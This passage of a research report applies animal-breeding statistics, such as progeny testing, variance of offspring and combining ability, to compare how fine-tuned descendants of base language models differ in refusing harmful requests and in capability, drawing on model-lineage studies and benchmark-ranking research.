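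Modelling the logarithm of the variance keeps the variance from going negative, whereas adding *v* directly to the variance can make it negative. It also makes *v* a proportional change, so effects on different traits are comparable. *Genetic heterogeneity of within-family variance of body weight in Atlantic salmon* reports a genetic standard deviation of 0.41 on this scale. Raising *v* by one standard deviation multiplies the variance by e^0.41, an increase of 51%, and lowering it by one standard deviation reduces the variance by 34%.

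Unequal variances also affect the estimates of *m*. If the variance between base models is 100, the shrinkage ratio λ is 0.25 for A and 1 for B. With five descendants each, A's average deviation gets a weight of 0.95 and B's gets 0.83, because five scores from a more variable family are weaker evidence.

### Which summary to report

The table gives five summaries of the invented families, again assuming normal distributions.

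| Summary | A | B | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 75 | 78 | Someone concerned with total harm from many descendants |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 10 | Someone predicting a new descendant or planning a test |
| 5th percentile | 66.8 | 61.6 | A developer promising customers a minimum level |
| Share below 60 | 0.1% | 3.6% | Someone enforcing a fixed limit |
| Expected best of ten | 82.7 | 93.4 | A developer who makes ten and keeps the best |

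If a website hosts thousands of descendants and people use them equally, the share of harmful requests they answer depends only on the mean. A's descendants would answer 25 in every 100 and B's would answer 22. The website's owner should prefer B, even though more of B's descendants are very poor.

A low quantile is the score that a chosen share of descendants, such as 5%, fall below. It is more useful than the share below a limit when users have different limits. Neither shows how bad the failures are, since a descendant that refuses 59% of requests and one that refuses 5% both count as one failure. The average of the worst 5% does reflect severity, and it is 64.7 for A and 57.4 for B.

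A developer who makes ten descendants and keeps the best wants a large spread. Breeders reason the same way when they plan to use only the highest-ranking offspring. *Practical Considerations When Using Mendelian Sampling Variances for Selection Decisions* recommends considering the variance among offspring in that case, and *Key Genetic Parameters for Population Management* explains that a parent with more variable offspring is more likely to produce at least one that ranks at the top. A large spread in safety also helps an attacker who fine-tunes repeatedly to find the least safe descendant.

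The relevant spread also depends on what the user already knows. Suppose that 84 of B's variance of 100 comes from differences between recipes and 16 from differences between random seeds. Someone releasing B for strangers to fine-tune faces the full standard deviation of 10 points, while someone who has settled on one recipe and knows its average result with B faces a standard deviation of only 4 points.

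### When a standard deviation misleads

Scores near 0 or 100 have little room to vary. Suppose the descendants of two base models have the same standard deviation in log-odds, 0.5, but one family refuses about 50% of requests and the other about 97%. Their standard deviations in percentage points are then roughly 12 and 1.5. A researcher who wants to know whether the second base model is unusually stable should compare the log-odds, or use harder requests that its descendants refuse less often. Someone enforcing a minimum refusal rate of 60% should compare percentages, because the small spread near 97% is an advantage for that purpose.

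The choice of scale can reverse a conclusion. Hill and Mulder report a reanalysis of litter sizes that transformed the data to a scale on which they were closer to normal. The estimated correlation between the average and the variance went from −0.73 to +0.28 in rabbits and from −0.64 to +0.70 in pigs. A claim that safer base models have more consistent descendants should therefore hold on more than one scale before anyone relies on it.

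A small spread can also mean that a base model's descendants are uniformly bad. If they average 30 with a standard deviation of 2, they are predictable, but practically all of them fall below the limit of 60. Ranking base models by spread alone would put this one ahead of both A and B.

Descendants can score close together even when fine-tuning has changed them all a lot. If a base model refused 95% of requests before fine-tuning and every descendant refuses between 53% and 57%, each has lost about 40 points. For one base model, the changes have the same standard deviation as the final scores, because subtracting the base model's own score moves every result by the same amount. The two standard deviations differ when researchers pool several base models. In the earlier example where every family lost 20 points, the final averages spread over 10 points, but the changes were all the same. The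 standard deviations also differ if researchers express each change as a percentage of the base model's own score, since a loss of 10 points is about 11% of 95 but 20% of 50. Changes help researchers study what fine-tuning does, but someone choosing a base model will care about the final scores.

The standard deviation may not reveal that a base model's descendants fall into two separate groups. Suppose 90% of them score around 81 and 10% around 49, with a standard deviation of 3 within each group. The family has a mean of about 78 and a standard deviation of about 10, just like B, but 10% of its descendants score below 60, nearly three times the share expected under a normal distribution.

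Two base models trained with the same recipe can produce descendants whose scores are spread differently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) retrained a small pretrained-only model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, 80 times on each of several mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions, each time after replacing its last layers with new random values. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the resulting models fell into two groups on a test of general knowledge. One group scored near 0% because they hadn't learned the answer format, while the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B didn't split in this way on the same mixture. Ordinary fine-tuning may not split descendants so sharply, because it doesn't erase any layers.

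Failed fine-tuning runs can make the mean misleading. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) compared two older language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, by fine-tuning each 1,000 times on samples of reviews. With 3,000 training examples, XLM-RoBERTa won most of the individual comparisons, but its failed runs kept its mean below BERT's. A developer who can discard a failed run and try again might reasonably choose XLM-RoBERTa, but BERT is the better choice for a developer who can't check the result. Plotting every descendant's score would reveal the failed runs.

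Descendants may also have similar scores because they have barely learned anything. When questions made up only 5% of Zhao and colleagues' mixture, most of the 80 models scored near 0%, so the spread was small. When questions made up more than 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. Likewise, a base model could appear to keep its refusals through fine-tuning because the recipe was too weak to change it. Researchers can detect this by also reporting how much each descendant improved at the task it was trained on.

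### How many descendants it takes

Hill and Mulder give the sampling variance of the logarithm of a variance estimated from *n* normally distributed records as about 2/(*n* − 1). The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so the relative standard error of its estimate is about 1/√(2(*n* − 1)), or 24% with 10 descendants and 10% with 50.

With ten descendants, the estimate of B's standard deviation would typically fall between 7.6 and 12.4 points. Even if researchers knew B's mean exactly, the implied share of descendants scoring below 60 would range from about 1% to 7%. With fifty descendants, that share would range from about 2% to 5%.

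According to Hill and Mulder, detecting a proportional difference in variance takes roughly twice as many records as detecting a difference in means of the same size in standard deviations. With 1,000 records in each of two groups, a true 10% difference in variance is only about 1.6 times its standard error. The fourfold difference between A and B is much easier to detect, but with ten descendants of each, its statistical significance would still be borderline.

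Estimates of *v* need shrinking for the same reason as estimates of *m*. No estimate comparable to the livestock ones appears to exist for base models, so suppose that *v* has a standard deviation of 0.3 among them, similar to the livestock median. The table compares the resulting weight on the observed log variance with the weight on the average from the earlier example, where λ was 2.25.

| Descendants | Relative error of the standard deviation | Weight on the log variance | Weight on the average |
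|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 24% | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 10% | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 200 | 5% | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The spread needs fifty descendants to get as much weight as the average gets from five. Checking whether 0.3 is the right figure would take far more. Mulder and colleagues concluded from simulations that breeders need at least 100 sires with 100 offspring each to estimate such quantities with reasonable precision. The equivalent for base models would be 100 models with 100 fine-tuned descendants each, or 10,000 descendants in total.

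These figures also assume that the descendants are independent draws from the recipes of interest. Fifty descendants made from five recipes with ten seeds each would give a good estimate of the variation between seeds, but the estimate of the variation between recipes would rest on only five recipes.

Noise in the test adds to the measured spread. *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports testing the same untuned model, Qwen3-8B, three times on 198 difficult science questions and getting scores with a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. If a refusal test were equally noisy, A's measured standard deviation of 5 would imply a true one of about 2.5, and B's 10 would imply about 9.0. Retesting one descendant can measure this noise but not the variation from training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the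 training seed produced roughly twice as much variance as the usual error bar, which reflects the limited number of test questions.

The amount of variation from training also depends on the test. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports variances across five seeds that correspond to standard deviations of about 0.3 points on one language task and 4.3 on another. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, harmfulness scores for five fine-tunes of a small Llama model with the same recipe ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. The spread on one test is therefore a poor predictor of the spread on another.

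The share below a limit is especially hard to estimate because it depends on the shape of the distribution's tail. If scores followed a *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution, and the standard deviations stayed the same, the share of A's descendants below 60 would rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. B's share would hardly change, falling from 3.6% to 3.4%. Counting failures avoids assuming a shape but requires many descendants. Even if B's true failure share were 3.6%, a sample of fifty descendants would include no failures about 16% of the time.

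When estimates of spread are this uncertain, using them may not improve decisions. *Strategies to improve on selection based on estimated breeding values* simulated 50 generations of a breeding program in which breeders also considered the variance in the genes each parent passes on. Predictions of that variance had an accuracy of 0.17, compared with 0.53 for breeding values. All three ways of using the variance predictions led to slightly less genetic progress than ignoring them.

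For base models, shrinkage limits the damage from unreliable estimates. Suppose we tested ten descendants each of A and B and got exactly their averages and standard deviations. With a typical variance of 50 and the weight of 0.29 from the table, the estimated standard deviations would be 6.4 and 7.8 points. If we treat the averages as exact, the estimated shares of descendants below 60 would be nearly equal, at 1.0% for A and 1.1% for B. With fifty descendants each, the same results would give estimated shares of 0.4% and 2.2%.

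## Choosing which descendants to test

The calculations so far take a base model's descendants as given. A researcher can get them by fine-tuning every base model with the same panel of recipes or by collecting models that other people have already published.

### Panels and found models

The residual in the earlier formula lumps together several things that now need separating:

score = average + base-model effect + recipe effect + interaction + noise.

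The recipe effect is how much a recipe raises or lowers scores on average across all base models. The interaction is any further effect the recipe has on this particular base model's score. Noise is the variation caused by the random seed and by error in the test.

In a panel, every base model gets every recipe, so the recipe effects add the same amount to each family's average and cancel when the researcher subtracts one average from another. Found families were made with different recipes, so the difference between their averages mixes the effects of the base models and the recipes.

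Suppose two base models are identical, and descendants of either one refuse 80% of harmful requests when fine-tuned for customer service and 10% when fine-tuned to remove refusal. If 80% of the first model's published descendants are for customer service and the rest have refusal removed, they refuse 66% of harmful requests on average. If the second model's descendants are split evenly between the two uses, they average 45%. The 21-point gap comes entirely from what people chose to do with the models, and testing more descendants would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't remove it.

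A researcher who knows the fine-tuning recipes can compare customer-service models only with other customer-service models, or estimate recipe effects alongside base-model effects, as breeders do with herd effects. Both methods need good documentation and recipes that people have applied to more than one base model.

Panels have the opposite weakness, because someone has to guess which recipes matter. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) reduces the guesswork by selecting the five most frequent base-model families, training methods and datasets among Hugging Face models whose labels mentioned parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA. The researchers then did the fine-tuning themselves, starting from instruction-tuned versions. Each ingredient of a recipe is therefore realistic, but the combinations may still be unusual, and the number of uploads is a poor guide to actual use. Cost also kept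 the researchers from testing much larger models or many more configurations.

### When the better parent depends on the recipe

Maize breeders faced a similar problem when they crossed inbred lines to produce hybrids. In 1942, Sprague and Tatum distinguished a line's general combining ability, the average performance of its hybrids, from specific combining ability, which is how much better or worse a particular cross does than the averages of its two lines would predict. General combining ability corresponds to a base model's parental value, and specific combining ability to base–recipe interaction, where a recipe's effect differs from one base model to another.

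In this invented example, researchers fine-tune base models P and Q with two recipes and measure how many harmful requests the descendants refuse.

| | Customer service | Refusal removal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 20 | 55 |
| Q | 80 | 50 | 65 |
| Average | 85 | 35 | 60 |

Q's parental value is +5 and P's is −5. The customer-service recipe has an effect of +25, so without any interaction P's customer-service descendants would score 60 − 5 + 25, or 80. They score 90, so the interaction is +10. P's interaction with refusal removal is −10. Q's interactions are −10 with customer service and +10 with refusal removal.

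The two parental values give equal weight to both recipes. If a share *p* of descendants are for customer service, P's family averages 20 + 70*p* and Q's averages 50 + 30*p*, so P is the better parent when *p* is above 0.75. At 95%, P leads by 8 points. A single parental value is therefore misleading both for a company that will only build customer-service models, which should choose P, and for someone worried about refusal removal, who should prefer Q.

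Some interactions change the size of a parent's advantage but not which parent is better. If Q's customer-service descendants refused 95% of requests instead of 80%, Q would lead by 5 points with one recipe and by 30 with the other.

An idea that Falconer published in 1952 helps show how often the order changes. He proposed treating one trait measured in two environments as two traits and estimating the genetic correlation between them. The figures given earlier for milk in different countries are correlations of this kind. For base models, the equivalent is the correlation between their true values under two recipes. If the variances are the same for every recipe, this correlation equals the variance of the base-model effects divided by the sum of that variance and the interaction variance.

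If those variances are 60 and 40, the correlation is 0.6. If the values are also normally distributed, two randomly chosen base models will rank in the same order under both recipes about 70% of the time. That figure rises to 86% at a correlation of 0.9 and falls to 60% at 0.3, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Falconer's approach can also be used to calculate how accurately descendants made with one recipe predict a base model's results under another. This accuracy is the accuracy under the tested recipe multiplied by the correlation between the two recipes. With λ at 2.25, testing twenty customer-service descendants gives an accuracy of 0.95 for customer service. If the correlation with refusal removal is 0.6, the same test gives an accuracy of only 0.57 for refusal removal, about the same as testing one descendant with its refusal removed (0.55).

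Parental value is a good summary when interactions are small compared with the differences between base models, or when the panel's mix of recipes matches the mix the reader cares about. Otherwise, researchers should report a separate value for each recipe or group of similar recipes.

Interactions also affect how to spend a fixed budget. Suppose the interaction variance is 40, the noise variance is 20, and the budget covers twenty descendants per base model. Five recipes with four seeds each give the base model's average an error variance of 40/5 + 20/20, or 9. Twenty recipes with one seed each reduce it to 3, but with only one seed per combination, nobody can tell an interaction from noise. Ten recipes with two seeds each give an error variance of 5 and are a reasonable compromise.

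### Family trees on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, the largest study of found descendants, collected the labels and model cards (developers' descriptions of their models) of 1.86 million models. Some labels identify a model's parent and whether the developer fine-tuned it, attached an adapter, merged it with another model or quantized it (converted it to a more compact number format). The study built family trees by linking each model to the parents named in its labels. It measured family resemblance using only the fine-tuning links, which leave each model with one parent.

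Many family trees are broad and shallow, but some lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations. Trees can also be lopsided. IBM's Granite 3.1 has 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, and thirteen of those are quantized copies. The other 128 all descend from two fine-tuned models among the eighteen. Treating all 146 as separate tests of Granite would mostly test what two developers did to it.

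To measure resemblance, the researchers turned each model's labels into a list of word counts, gave less weight to words that many models share, and compared the lists. Members of one family were more alike than randomly chosen models, and siblings were more alike than parent and child. If fine-tuning changed labels at random, siblings would differ more from each other than from their parent, so developers working separately must have been changing the labels in similar ways.

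The drift is easy to see in individual labels:

- About 15% of the recorded links between parent and child involve a change of license, typically from a company's own restrictive license to a permissive one. This sometimes appears to break the parent's terms.
- Task labels change in 23% of cases.
- Lists of supported languages get shorter and move toward English.
- A child's model card is about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives' cards contain a phrase such as "automatically generated".

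The researchers used only metadata and didn't run the models, so their results don't show whether refusal or honesty also drifts in a common direction. Some of the resemblance between siblings may come from developers using the same software, if it fills in labels for them. The researchers also counted two sizes of the same company's model as separate families, and missed all undeclared relationships.

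Hugging Face's records omit many parent-child relationships between models. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 30% of models on the site list a parent, fewer than 15% report an accuracy score, and fewer than 40% have a model card. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found cards for 67% of models, but the two studies used different snapshots and may have counted cards differently.

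### A census of small models

*Safety Direction Adapter* includes behavioral tests. Han and Takahashi began with a census of text-generation models with 1–2 billion parameters, using a snapshot from January 2026. Llama-3.2-1B had 845 fine-tuned derivatives, while OLMo-2-1B had 6.

They then collected derivatives of four base models, including adapters, and filtered them by keywords about fine-tuning and safety. They used a language model to check whether each remaining derivative's page stated the task, the training method, the dataset and any safety measures or intentions.

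| Base model | Collected | Kept by keyword | Dataset stated | All four stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,253 | 521 (42%) | 148 | 24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 562 | 388 (69%) | 112 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 549 | 159 (29%) | 55 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 324 | 230 (71%) | 47 | 8 |
| Total | 2,688 | 1,298 (48%) | 362 | 65 |

Only 13% of the derivatives had a stated dataset, and 2.4% had answers to all four questions. The keyword filter kept 71% of Gemma's derivatives but 29% of DeepSeek's. If careful developers write more documentation and also make safer models, a filter like this selects different kinds of descendants for different base models.

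Han and Takahashi then narrowed their selection to 14 models from two families. Two are the instruction-tuned models that serve as reference points, and one is the pretrained-only version of Llama-3.2-1B. The rest are seven Llama descendants and four Qwen descendants.

Each model was scored on five sets of harmful requests before the paper's proposed repair was applied. The reported average loss of safety for Llama is 4.9 points, but this average includes the pretrained-only model as a descendant, and that model scored 17.5 points below the instruction-tuned one. Without it, the average is 3.1 points. The four Qwen descendants scored 0.7 points higher on average than their reference model.

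The 3.8-point difference between the two families' averages is weak evidence that Qwen is the better parent. Changes varied widely within each family, from a loss of 14.2 points to a gain of 6.2 for Llama, and from a loss of 13.5 to a gain of 18.5 for Qwen. If we treat the descendants as random samples, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points.

The recipes differed as well. Two Llama descendants trained to call software functions lost 1.1 and 5.7 points, while a Qwen descendant trained for the same purpose had the gain of 18.5. Both Llama models learned from example answers, but the Qwen model learned by reinforcement learning on three other datasets, and its model card mentions penalties relating to refusal. Among coding models, the Qwen descendant lost 13.5 points and the Llama descendant lost 3.1, again with different datasets. These results could reflect base–recipe interaction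 or just different recipes, and only a panel could separate the two.

A short description of how a descendant was trained may not predict its result either. A Llama descendant trained on a content-safety dataset lost 14.2 points, while one whose developer had deliberately removed refusal lost only 1.9. Han and Takahashi gave every model the same opening instructions, which included refusing unsafe requests, so the losses might differ in ordinary use.

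### Who makes the descendants

Skilled developers may prefer certain base models, and the descendants of those models then do well partly because of the developers' skill. Dairy breeders call a similar problem preferential treatment. A farmer gives a few valuable cows better feed or housing than the rest of the herd, so their milk records make their genes seem better than they are.

Dassonneville, Baur and colleagues (2012), in *Inclusion of cow records in genomic evaluations and impact on bias*, measured this in three French breeds by estimating cows' breeding values with and without the cows' own milk records. Adding the records raised the estimates for elite cows by 0.17 to 0.41 genetic standard deviations, depending on the breed, but by only 0.06 to 0.14 for cows chosen almost at random. As a check, they repeated the comparison for the number of white blood cells in the milk, a health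 trait that preferential treatment is unlikely to affect, and found much smaller changes, at most 0.11.

Breeders respond by leaving out elite cows' own records or adjusting them before use. A researcher could similarly exclude descendants made by the base model's developer or by a few leading teams, and see whether the ranking changes. Testing an ability those teams had no reason to improve might also help. If a family's advantage appears only on the benchmarks its developers advertise, the developers' work is a likely cause.

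A bull's daughters can also share special treatment within a single herd. In *Correcting overestimation of approximate traditional reliabilities with herd-sire interactions*, Tabet, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) describe a bull with 377 daughters, all in one herd, whose published reliability (the square of accuracy) for milk was 0.97. They consider the figure too high because the bull's effect on his daughters' performance can't be separated from the effect of how that herd treated them.

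For a bull with *n* daughters spread evenly over *H* herds, reliability is roughly

*s*/(*s* + *t*/*H* + *e*/*n*),

where *s* is the variance in what sires transmit, *t* is the variance of the treatment shared by one sire's daughters in one herd, and *e* is the remaining variance. In Tabet and colleagues' simulation, *s* and *t* were both 5. Even an unlimited number of daughters in one herd would therefore give a reliability of only 0.5, while spreading them over ten herds would raise it to 0.91. An approximation that ignored *t* overestimated reliability by more than 0.40 for bulls used in only one or two herds.

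The remedies are to spread daughters over more herds and to include the shared treatment in the statistical model, as in the USDA's method. For found descendants, this means limiting how many come from one developer and estimating an effect for each combination of developer and base model. Tabet and colleagues also use a quick check borrowed from citation counts, in which a sire has an index of *n* if it has at least *n* daughters in each of *n* herds. With developers in place of herds, a base model with 200 descendants might have an index of 11 or of 4, depending on how evenly they are spread. The data also have to be connected, as explained earlier.

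### Failures that nobody publishes

Suppose each developer makes ten descendants and publishes only the one with the highest refusal rate. If the descendants' refusal rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the earlier example of base model B, the published models will average about 15 points above the typical descendant, with a standard deviation of about 6 points. The family will look both safer and more consistent than it is.

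Developers more often choose by performance on the intended task, which biases the refusal rate if the two are correlated. With a correlation of −0.3 among the ten attempts, choosing the best performer lowers the published refusal rate by about 5 points on average. This would make every family look less safe, but it would make the comparison between base models unfair only if developers select more strongly, or the correlation is stronger, in some families than in others.

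Breeders had a similar problem when they began using DNA tests to choose which young bulls would have daughters. *Accounting for genomic pre-selection in national BLUP evaluations in dairy cattle* (Patry and Ducrocq, 2011) proposed including the DNA-based estimates for every candidate, even culled bulls. Public repositories rarely hold the records this would need. A panel avoids the problem if its researchers report every run.

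### Wrong parents and shared ancestors

Wrongly recorded parents make families look more alike than they are. If 10% of the descendants listed under a base model belong to randomly chosen other families, a 10-point advantage over those families will appear as 9 points on average. Errors do more damage when they are systematic, for instance if developers who train a model to cause harm are more likely to hide its parent.

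In *Spanner*, Ritch (2026) compared model weights to check 101 parents declared on Hugging Face. Two of the models appeared to be unrelated to their declared parents. Others were related but closer to another model. Eight runs from one project listed Qwen3-1.7B, the instruction-tuned model, but were far closer to the pretrained-only Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Ritch does not call these listings wrong. If they are wrong, anyone measuring how much fine-tuning reduced refusal in those eight runs would be using the wrong model's score as the baseline.

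Some people also have reasons to lie about a model's lineage. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, consider someone who copies a model's grandparent and presents it as the parent to claim credit. In a progeny test, this would make the descendant appear one generation closer to the base model and credit the base model with an intermediate developer's work.

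Breeders confirm parentage with DNA tests. When a parent is unknown, they can assign the animal to a group of similar origin and estimate the group's average. This lets them use the animal's record without crediting it to a particular bull. When a model's base is unknown, researchers could similarly group it with others by architecture and date.

Even when their parentage is recorded correctly, many descendants are not independent. Suppose twenty models descend from one fine-tuned version of a base model, and half of the residual variance comes from that shared fine-tuning. Any two of them have a residual correlation of 0.5, so the twenty together provide only as much information as 20/(1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 1.9, independent descendants. Breeders account for relatives by including their relationships in BLUP (best linear unbiased prediction). For models, adding an effect for each intermediate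 parent would do the same, if the family tree is known.

Merges are harder to place. According to Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, merging is about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models. The parents are usually fine-tuned versions of one base model, so the merged model normally belongs to the same family. It is somewhat like a calf whose parents are half-siblings, except that a merge can have more than two parents and combine them in any proportions. Even if the proportions are known, they don't determine the expected refusal rate, because averaging the parents' weights doesn't necessarily average their behavior.

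### Recovering parentage from the models

Researchers can recover some missing parents from the models' weights. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *On the Origin of Llamas*, found that the largest difference between two models' corresponding weights grows with the number of fine-tuning runs between them in the family tree. This identifies close relatives, but not which one came first. To determine the order, they used the fact that extreme weights become more common during general training and less common during specialized fine-tuning. An algorithm then chose the tree that best fitted both patterns. It recovered the Llama 2 family without error, though the researchers had to specify which kind of training each model had received.

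Later methods are cheap enough to use on whole repositories. Ritch's method can compare models of different sizes and with different tokenizers. Comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters with one another would take about 17 hours and $30 of computing, plus download time. In a test on documented families, the method separated 82 of 83 parent–child pairs from unrelated models by different developers. The exception was Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta made by cutting down a larger model and then training it extensively. Heavy further training can hide a relationship, and the method doesn't show which model descends from which.

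Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, compare small samples of the weights, about 100 to 300 MB from a model that takes up 15 GB. Their tool chose the right parent for all 13 test models that had one among the eight candidates. It can also estimate the recipe of a merge. If *y* is the merged model's sample and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the samples from its possible parents, the tool looks for proportions that add up to 1 and make

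*y* ≈ *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + …

Models fine-tuned from one base are nearly identical, so fitting the proportions directly gives unstable answers. Because the proportions add up to 1, the tool can subtract the shared base from every sample and fit only the changes made by fine-tuning, which are much easier to tell apart. For one published merge, the estimated proportions were within 0.011 of the true ones. The method works less well when two possible parents were trained on overlapping data, and it can't identify a parent that is missing from its database.

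Some companies offer a model only through an online service, so outsiders cannot inspect its weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model's parent without inspecting weights, using the probability that each model assigns to given answers. Fine-tuning raises this probability for the training examples, and later descendants keep part of the increase. When the researchers had the actual training examples, their method identified 74% of parents correctly, compared with about 17% for guessing in a tree of seven models. They assumed that they knew the original model and all the possible training tasks, that no generation was missing and that no models had been merged.

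None of the methods based on weights can detect distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student may behave much like the teacher without containing any of its weights. In a progeny test, the student counts as a descendant of the model it started from, and the teacher's outputs are part of the recipe. If the student refuses harmful requests well, the teacher's outputs might be the reason, so a researcher who doesn't know about the distillation could give the base model too much credit.

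Identifying an unlabeled model's parent also leaves most of its training recipe unknown. It can place the model in the right family, but comparing two families fairly still requires knowing what developers trained the descendants on.

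## Capability after fine-tuning and whether it can be predicted

Researchers who make the descendants themselves know exactly what went into each one. To measure capability this way, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 base models on each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 descendants. They call what they measure "model potential", which is close to parental value.

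### A panel of 1,464 descendants

The 61 models belong to six series (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, GPT-2, Pythia and Yi) and have between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. Some are only pretrained, and others are instruction-tuned. Most papers call such a series a family, but this report continues to use "family" for the descendants of one base model.

Zhang and colleagues considered only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, and 37 qualified. They dropped seven that require long written answers because these benchmarks are slow to run and too hard for the smallest models. They dropped six more because fine-tuning on them gave odd results, such as no improvement in over 20% of the models. The remaining 24 are mostly multiple-choice and cover language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine.

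For each model on each benchmark, the researchers trained a LoRA adapter for five passes through the benchmark's training examples. They tried three learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights), kept the version that did best on separate validation questions, and scored it on the test questions. They could then rank all 61 models on every benchmark twice, once by the model's own score and once by its fine-tuned descendant's score.

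To compare two rankings they used Kendall's τ, which looks at every possible pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

τ is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The three models from the first section refused 95%, 90% and 85% of harmful requests, and their descendants averaged 60%, 80% and 70%. Only the second and third models keep their order, so the rankings agree on one pair and disagree on two, and τ is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33.

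The 24 benchmarks form 276 pairs. The average τ between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.52 when models were ranked by their own scores and 0.76 when they were ranked by their descendants' scores, and τ rose for 274 of the 276 pairs. Leaving ties aside, two benchmarks on average put a pair of models in the same order 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 88% of the time after it. For 61 models, this means two benchmarks disagreed on about 440 pairs of models before fine-tuning and about 220 after it.

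Some changes were much larger than the average. The average τ between NQ-Open, a test of short factual questions, and the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 before fine-tuning to 0.74 after. The τ between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis on the table of scores, which had a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first principal component is the single number per model that reproduces as much of the table's variation as possible. It accounted for 70% of the variation in the models' own scores and 86% of the variation in their descendants' scores (93% among the Qwen models alone). Models pretrained with more compute tended to have a higher first component.

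These results suggest that the interaction between base model and recipe is small for capability, at least when every recipe is ordinary training for a benchmark. If the scores were normally distributed, a τ of 0.76 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.93 between a base model's values under two recipes. With a correlation that high, one parental value is a fair summary of a base model, and a developer whose task isn't among the 24 can learn something from the ranking.

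However, the figure depends on which models are in the set. The largest has 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and almost any test will rank a 14-billion-parameter Qwen above a 70-million-parameter Pythia. This size range can't explain the rise from 0.52 to 0.76, because the models were the same both times. But it is probably part of the reason the figure is as high as 0.76, so someone choosing among five models of similar size should expect less agreement.

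### Why own scores mislead

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that models differ in how well their earlier training prepared them for each test. A simple way to write this is

own score = ability + familiarity with the test + noise.

Suppose model X's pretraining data included many multiple-choice science questions and model Y's included hardly any. X scores 62 on a science benchmark and Y scores 55. After both train on the same few thousand science questions, X scores 66 and Y scores 71. X improved less because it had already gained most of the benefit of such practice in pretraining. On another benchmark, Y might be the one that had more practice, so the two benchmarks would rank the models differently even if both measured the same ability. Equal training makes all models about equally familiar with the task, so the remaining differences in their scores mostly reflect ability. This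 would explain the earlier finding that two mathematics benchmarks agree better after brief training on the task.

Equal training can't remove every advantage one base model has over another. If a model memorized the answers to the test questions during pretraining, its descendants may retain them.

To check the explanation, Zhang and colleagues compared the benchmark rankings with rankings by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. They used articles from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and arXiv written in 2025, after the release of every model in the study, so no model could have trained on them. They left out Gemma models because their software couldn't measure those models' perplexity reliably. Before fine-tuning, the two sets of rankings agreed at an average τ of 0.48. When the researchers fine-tuned the models for both kinds of test, agreement rose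 to 0.74.

For pretrained-only models, perplexity before fine-tuning agreed with benchmark rankings after fine-tuning at 0.78, enough to predict most of the order without making any descendants. For instruction-tuned models, the figure was only 0.51. Instruction tuning tends to raise benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text, which confounds the comparison.

Among models of the same size, though, perplexity is a poor predictor of performance after fine-tuning. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* uses 50 variants of one 1-billion-parameter model, each trained further with a different objective or mix of data. The variant with lower perplexity did better after fine-tuning in only 33% to 38% of pairs, depending on the task, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. These figures correspond to Kendall correlations of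 about −0.34 to −0.24, compared with 0.78 for the pretrained-only models of many sizes.

One likely reason is that perplexity is good at telling large models from small ones. Another is that some of the 50 variants had learned to fill gaps in a text instead of continuing it, which helped them after fine-tuning but hurt their ordinary perplexity. A version of perplexity based on filling gaps picked the better variant in 61% to 70% of pairs. A classifier that combined five such indicators reached 73% to 75%, and most of its mistakes were on variants that performed similarly after fine-tuning.

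### What the panel leaves out

Zhang and colleagues kept only the best of several descendants for each model and benchmark, so their results don't show how much descendants vary and can't separate base–recipe interaction from noise. Keeping the best attempt also favors models with more variable results. If the three learning rates acted like random draws, the best of three would average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. That would add 3.4 points for a model whose attempts have a standard deviation of 4 points, but less than 1 point for a model with a standard deviation of 1 point.

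The available computing power limited the panel to models of at most 14 billion parameters. Open-weight models now have up to a trillion parameters, and fine-tuning the largest ones 24 times each would cost far more than this whole panel did.

Another limitation, which matters more for safety, is that the researchers tested each descendant only on the benchmark that matched its training. A base model whose descendants learned mathematics well but lost all their other abilities would still rank near the top. The researchers also dropped the benchmarks on which fine-tuning often failed, which may have removed some of the cases where base models respond differently to the same recipe.

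### When more pretraining makes a worse parent

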